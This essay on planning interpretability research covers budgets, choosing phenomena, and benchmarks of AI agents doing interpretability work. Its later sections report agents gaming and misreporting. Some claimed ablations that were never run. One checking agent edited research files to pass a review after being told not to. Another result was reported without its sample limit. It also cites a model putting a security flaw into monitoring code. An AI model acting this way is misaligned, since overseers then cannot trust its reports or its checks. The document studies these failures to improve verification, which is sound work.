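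Humphreys and Jacobs also ran simulations with 100, 400 or 1,600 cases and detailed evidence on none, 50 or 100 of them. More cases usually improved estimates of average effects. But when the question was which of two possible routes a cause used, detailed evidence improved the estimates and extra cases added almost nothing. Researchers who study circuits often try to answer this kind of question.

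Studying cases in detail and adding more cases both had diminishing returns. In one simulation with a possible third factor, researchers learned about as much from detailed evidence on 50 of 100 cases as from expanding the sample to 1,600. After that, adding cases helped more than studying the other 50 in detail.

The best mix also depends on cost. In another simulation, three designs were about equally informative. If a basic observation costs 1 and detailed evidence on a case costs d, their costs are:

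| Design | Cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, all in detail | 100 + 100d | d is below 6 |
| 400 cases, 50 in detail | 400 + 50d | d is between 6 and 24 |
| 1,600 cases, none in detail | 1,600 | d is above 24 |

If AI agents reduced d from 30 to 10, a team would do better with a mix of depth and breadth than with breadth alone. The exact thresholds apply only to that simulation, which assumes that the evidence is accurate.

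### Which phenomena deserve months

A team cannot use any of these models to decide whether a phenomenon is worth explaining. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that researchers spend too much effort on surprising effects that seldom occur in practice. One example is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly but only much later starts to get new examples right. Grokking occurs mainly in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

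One paper distinguishes narrow explanations, which fit one puzzle, from broad theories that make predictions elsewhere. Its example of a narrow explanation uses a network that showed grokking. The number of primes among the network's rounded weights closely tracked its performance on new examples. This happened because the weights started small and grew during training, and 0 and 1 are not prime. The pattern is real, but a method that encouraged prime weights would be useless.

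An artificial phenomenon can be worth studying if it tests a broader idea. The modular-addition networks came from research on grokking and have little practical use. But the work suggested that a sudden jump in performance can hide steady progress inside a network, and researchers can look for the same pattern in other networks.

Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that nobody can predict the value of research exactly, but argue that a noisy estimate is better than a random one. That is reasonable, though they don't test whether researchers who estimate usefulness in advance make better choices. They also make an exception for phenomena that matter in practice, since even a narrow explanation of these may be valuable.

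Before committing months to a phenomenon, a team can adapt several questions from their checklist:

- Does it occur in real use, and if not, what belief does it challenge?
- What would the explanation predict outside the original setting?
- What result would prove the explanation wrong?
- What is the best realistic outcome if the study succeeds?

Nanda also suggests that teams concerned with safety ask whether interpretability researchers are better placed than others to do the work. If ordinary software testing can find the cause of a fault, months of circuit analysis are hard to justify.

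### An illustrative plan for 480 days

Four researchers working five days a week for 24 weeks have 480 working days between them. The plan below illustrates one way to divide those days. No one has tested it against others, and a team should change the numbers to suit how long its own work takes.

| Stage | Days | Division | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60 | 20 candidates, 3 days each | After three days, even if the result is unclear |
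| Short trials | 60 | 6 candidates, 2 weeks each | After two weeks, or sooner if the main idea fails |
| Deep studies | 180 | 2 phenomena, 90 days each | When 30 days of work add little |
| Independent re-examination | 60 | 30 days per study | When each main claim has passed or failed a new test |
| Other models | 60 | 30 days per study | At a clear difference, once the team has described it |
| Reserve | 60 | Not assigned in advance | At the end of the project |

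#### Survey and short trials

The 20 candidates should cover different kinds of behaviour rather than just the 20 easiest. Abdullah Almaatouq, in an essay for the University of Pennsylvania, recommends that social scientists list the ways possible experiments can differ, sample across the full range, and then build theories to explain the differences. An interpretability team could classify behaviours by whether they take one step or several, whether they occur in templates or natural text, and whether the model usually succeeds or fails, then pick candidates from different combinations.

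For each candidate, one researcher spends the first day measuring the behaviour and collecting failures. They spend the second testing the simplest explanations, such as a confusing instruction or a shortcut in the prompts, and the third either running repeated automated searches on resampled prompts or looking through active features. The results are good enough to choose what to study next, but not to estimate how common something is. Even if the candidates were a random sample, finding a clear mechanism in 5 of 20 would be compatible with a true share from about 9% to 49%.

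The team then ranks the candidates by the value of a good explanation and the progress so far. It picks the top four, plus two at random from the other 16. If the random pair does as well as the top four, the team may be favouring the wrong things in its ranking, although six trials are only weak evidence of this.

Each trial takes one researcher two weeks. By the third day, the researcher writes down a prediction that should fail if the explanation is wrong. A candidate advances if the prediction comes true on new prompts and no simpler explanation predicts the same result. Four trials run at once, then the other two. During the second round, the two free researchers prepare the tests for other models, using 20 of the 60 days set aside for that stage.

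If only one candidate passes, the team should study that one and spend the other 90 days on new trials. Promoting a weak candidate to fill the second slot would waste most of that time.

#### Deep studies

Two researchers work on each phenomenon for nine weeks. Before they begin, they decide how strong a claim they want to defend, from "these parts matter" to "this is the algorithm", and set aside test prompts, including some that the model gets wrong. They review the work every three weeks.

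Suppose an explanation reproduces 20% of the model's errors at the start, 55% after 30 days and 60% after 60 days. The second month added only 5 points, so those 30 days would probably have been more useful elsewhere. A month of little progress is still worthwhile if it reveals a serious fault in the explanation.

This stopping rule is wrong when the explanation is useful only once it is nearly complete. In that case, the researchers should expect slow progress and stop only if they no longer believe they can finish within the budget.

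#### Re-examination, other models and the reserve

The two pairs then exchange studies. Each receives the other's claims, code and data, but designs its own tests. It first reruns the main experiment, then tries other ablations and unusual inputs and examines the model's errors. If a main claim fails, the original pair narrows it or uses some of the reserve to repair it.

The team tests whether parts with the same function exist in other models and play the same role there, first in another seed of the same model, if one exists, and then in a second model family. If the mechanism clearly differs, describing the difference is more useful than testing a fourth or fifth model.

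The reserve is for failed tests, surprising results and writing. A team that assigns all 480 days at the start will probably take the time for these from re-examination, because that stage comes late and may produce unwelcome results.

### Other teams and deadlines

A student with 24 weeks has 120 days, while four researchers with two weeks to investigate an urgent incident have 40. These illustrative budgets show how the division changes:

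| Stage | Team of four | Student | Urgent incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Short trials | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| Deep study | 180 | 60 | 16 |
| Independent re-examination | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Other models | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Reserve | 60 | 10 | 4 |
| **Total days** | **480** | **120** | **40** |

The student surveys five candidates for two days each, tries two of them and studies one in depth. Using published circuits and small open models saves set-up time. The student can get an independent check by swapping projects with another student, each spending ten days on the other's work.

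By the square-root rule, a large laboratory with ten times the team's budget should increase both the number of candidates it tries, from six to about 19, and the time it spends on each, from ten days to about 32. It can also staff a separate group for re-examination and run a survey large enough to estimate how common something is. If several groups each need a different model explained, the rule applies to each model separately.

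In an urgent incident, researchers already know which phenomenon to study. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may have meant to do harm or may have been confused, and developers are unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened. The researchers therefore spend the six survey days searching logs for similar events and the eight trial days examining competing explanations of this one. They then look for changes to the prompt or the model's activations that would have different effects under each explanation.

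Researchers can stop investigating a model's behavior when one explanation has predicted the results of new tests and the main alternatives have failed. If that hasn't happened by the deadline, they should report which explanations remain. A company may have to restrict its model before anyone knows the cause of the behavior.

### How well AI agents do this work

AI agents could change all these budgets if their results are reliable. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it comes from models that are no longer the newest.

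*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. For each concept, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent could write test passages and see which features the passages activated. Its score for each concept was the average of three measures of the chosen feature.

| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
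|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with other features | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How well it steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent scored best on each measure. The top agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. Many agents designed sensible comparisons and then misread the results. In the two-stage example, this kind of shared error can cancel the benefit of a larger sample.

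Finding a feature is a smaller job than explaining a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The agents received each circuit and had to work out what each of its parts did, for a total of 163 parts across all the circuits. They used a system called HYVE, which has them observe a part, propose a role for it and test that proposal by intervening.

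The best agent correctly assigned 79% of the parts to one of five general roles, and another agent correctly described 83% of the tasks. The stronger models could usually form a plausible hypothesis easily, but they found it harder to test. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time but designed weaker tests.

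The researchers also ran Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without HYVE's fixed steps. It ran a causal test on only 15. On 12 it relied on observation, and on the other four it guessed from examples without loading the model being studied. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as the same underlying model did with HYVE. A team that checked only the final answers would not have noticed that about half of them lacked causal evidence.

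#### Famous circuits make poor tests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six published circuits with human experts' explanations. The agent looked competitive, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the name circuit's heads and their roles from memory. When the researchers corrupted most of the experimental results, the agent's performance fell, so it was not relying on memory alone.

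The published explanations were not always reliable either. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled "previous token", but on 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this and disagreed with the label would have lost marks.

Giving the agent more freedom to investigate didn't clearly help. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component but did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues point out that the scores don't measure how well the agent investigated, so they might not reflect an advantage on less familiar circuits.

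### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan argued that the hard part was now reviewing and trusting agents' results, rather than getting agents to run experiments. Some agents claimed to have done ablation studies that did not appear in their code. To validate the parts of a circuit, one agent only checked that they were on its own list of parts.

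Chenhao Tan and colleagues then measured the effort needed to check research. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), people and an AI agent reviewed 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. They checked claims against the evidence, reran the code and tested whether the findings held elsewhere. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, which could be as small as a missing package or as serious as a result that changed on a second run.

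People took 2.2 hours on average to check a project. The checking agent usually took under 30 minutes for research by agents and about an hour for research by people. It found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, and 51 that they missed. In one project, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full set, the correlation was 0.72.

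The other 20 problems are a reason to keep people involved. Early versions of the checking agent also sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass, even after being told not to. Only one person reviewed each project, and the reviewers were among the paper's authors, so some of the 51 extra problems may reflect different readings of the checklist.

Checking a thousand agent results at 2.2 hours each would take one person 275 eight-hour days. A team that only wants an average can check a random sample of 100 instead, which would take about 28 days and estimate the share that have faults to within about 10 percentage points. That may be enough to correct a survey, but a team that plans to act on one particular explanation needs to check that explanation itself.

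In the two-stage example, with set-up at one day, 120 days were enough for 60 phenomena. Adding 2.2 hours of human checking to each reduces that to about 52. If each phenomenon instead needs three days of new tests designed by a person, the number falls to 24. Checking adds little time for simple measurements, but it can take up most of the time when the claim is about how a mechanism works.

In long projects, people also have to spend time finding out what the agents did. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that people needed substantial time to work out which approaches had succeeded, failed or been abandoned, and that some apparent progress did not survive scrutiny. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), agents greatly shortened the development of a search system for telecom support tickets at modest cost,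 but still needed human "babysitting". Neither project was interpretability research, but agents doing interpretability research would create the same kind of work for their supervisors.

Agents' records can reduce the time this supervision takes. Bai and colleagues used a Goodfire tool that saves an agent's code and output in notebooks, so a reviewer can see whether an experiment ran and what it returned. A team can also require every agent to record its prediction before a test and to keep failed runs.

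In the 480-day plan, the survey is the safest stage to start using agents, because the team can catch their mistakes in later stages. The agents could examine 60 candidates instead of 20, while the researchers spend some of the 60 survey days checking a random sample by hand, including candidates the agents rejected. If the agents' rankings agree with the researchers', the team can trust agents with more of the next survey. If not, the team has lost some survey time but has not yet committed 90 days to the wrong phenomenon.
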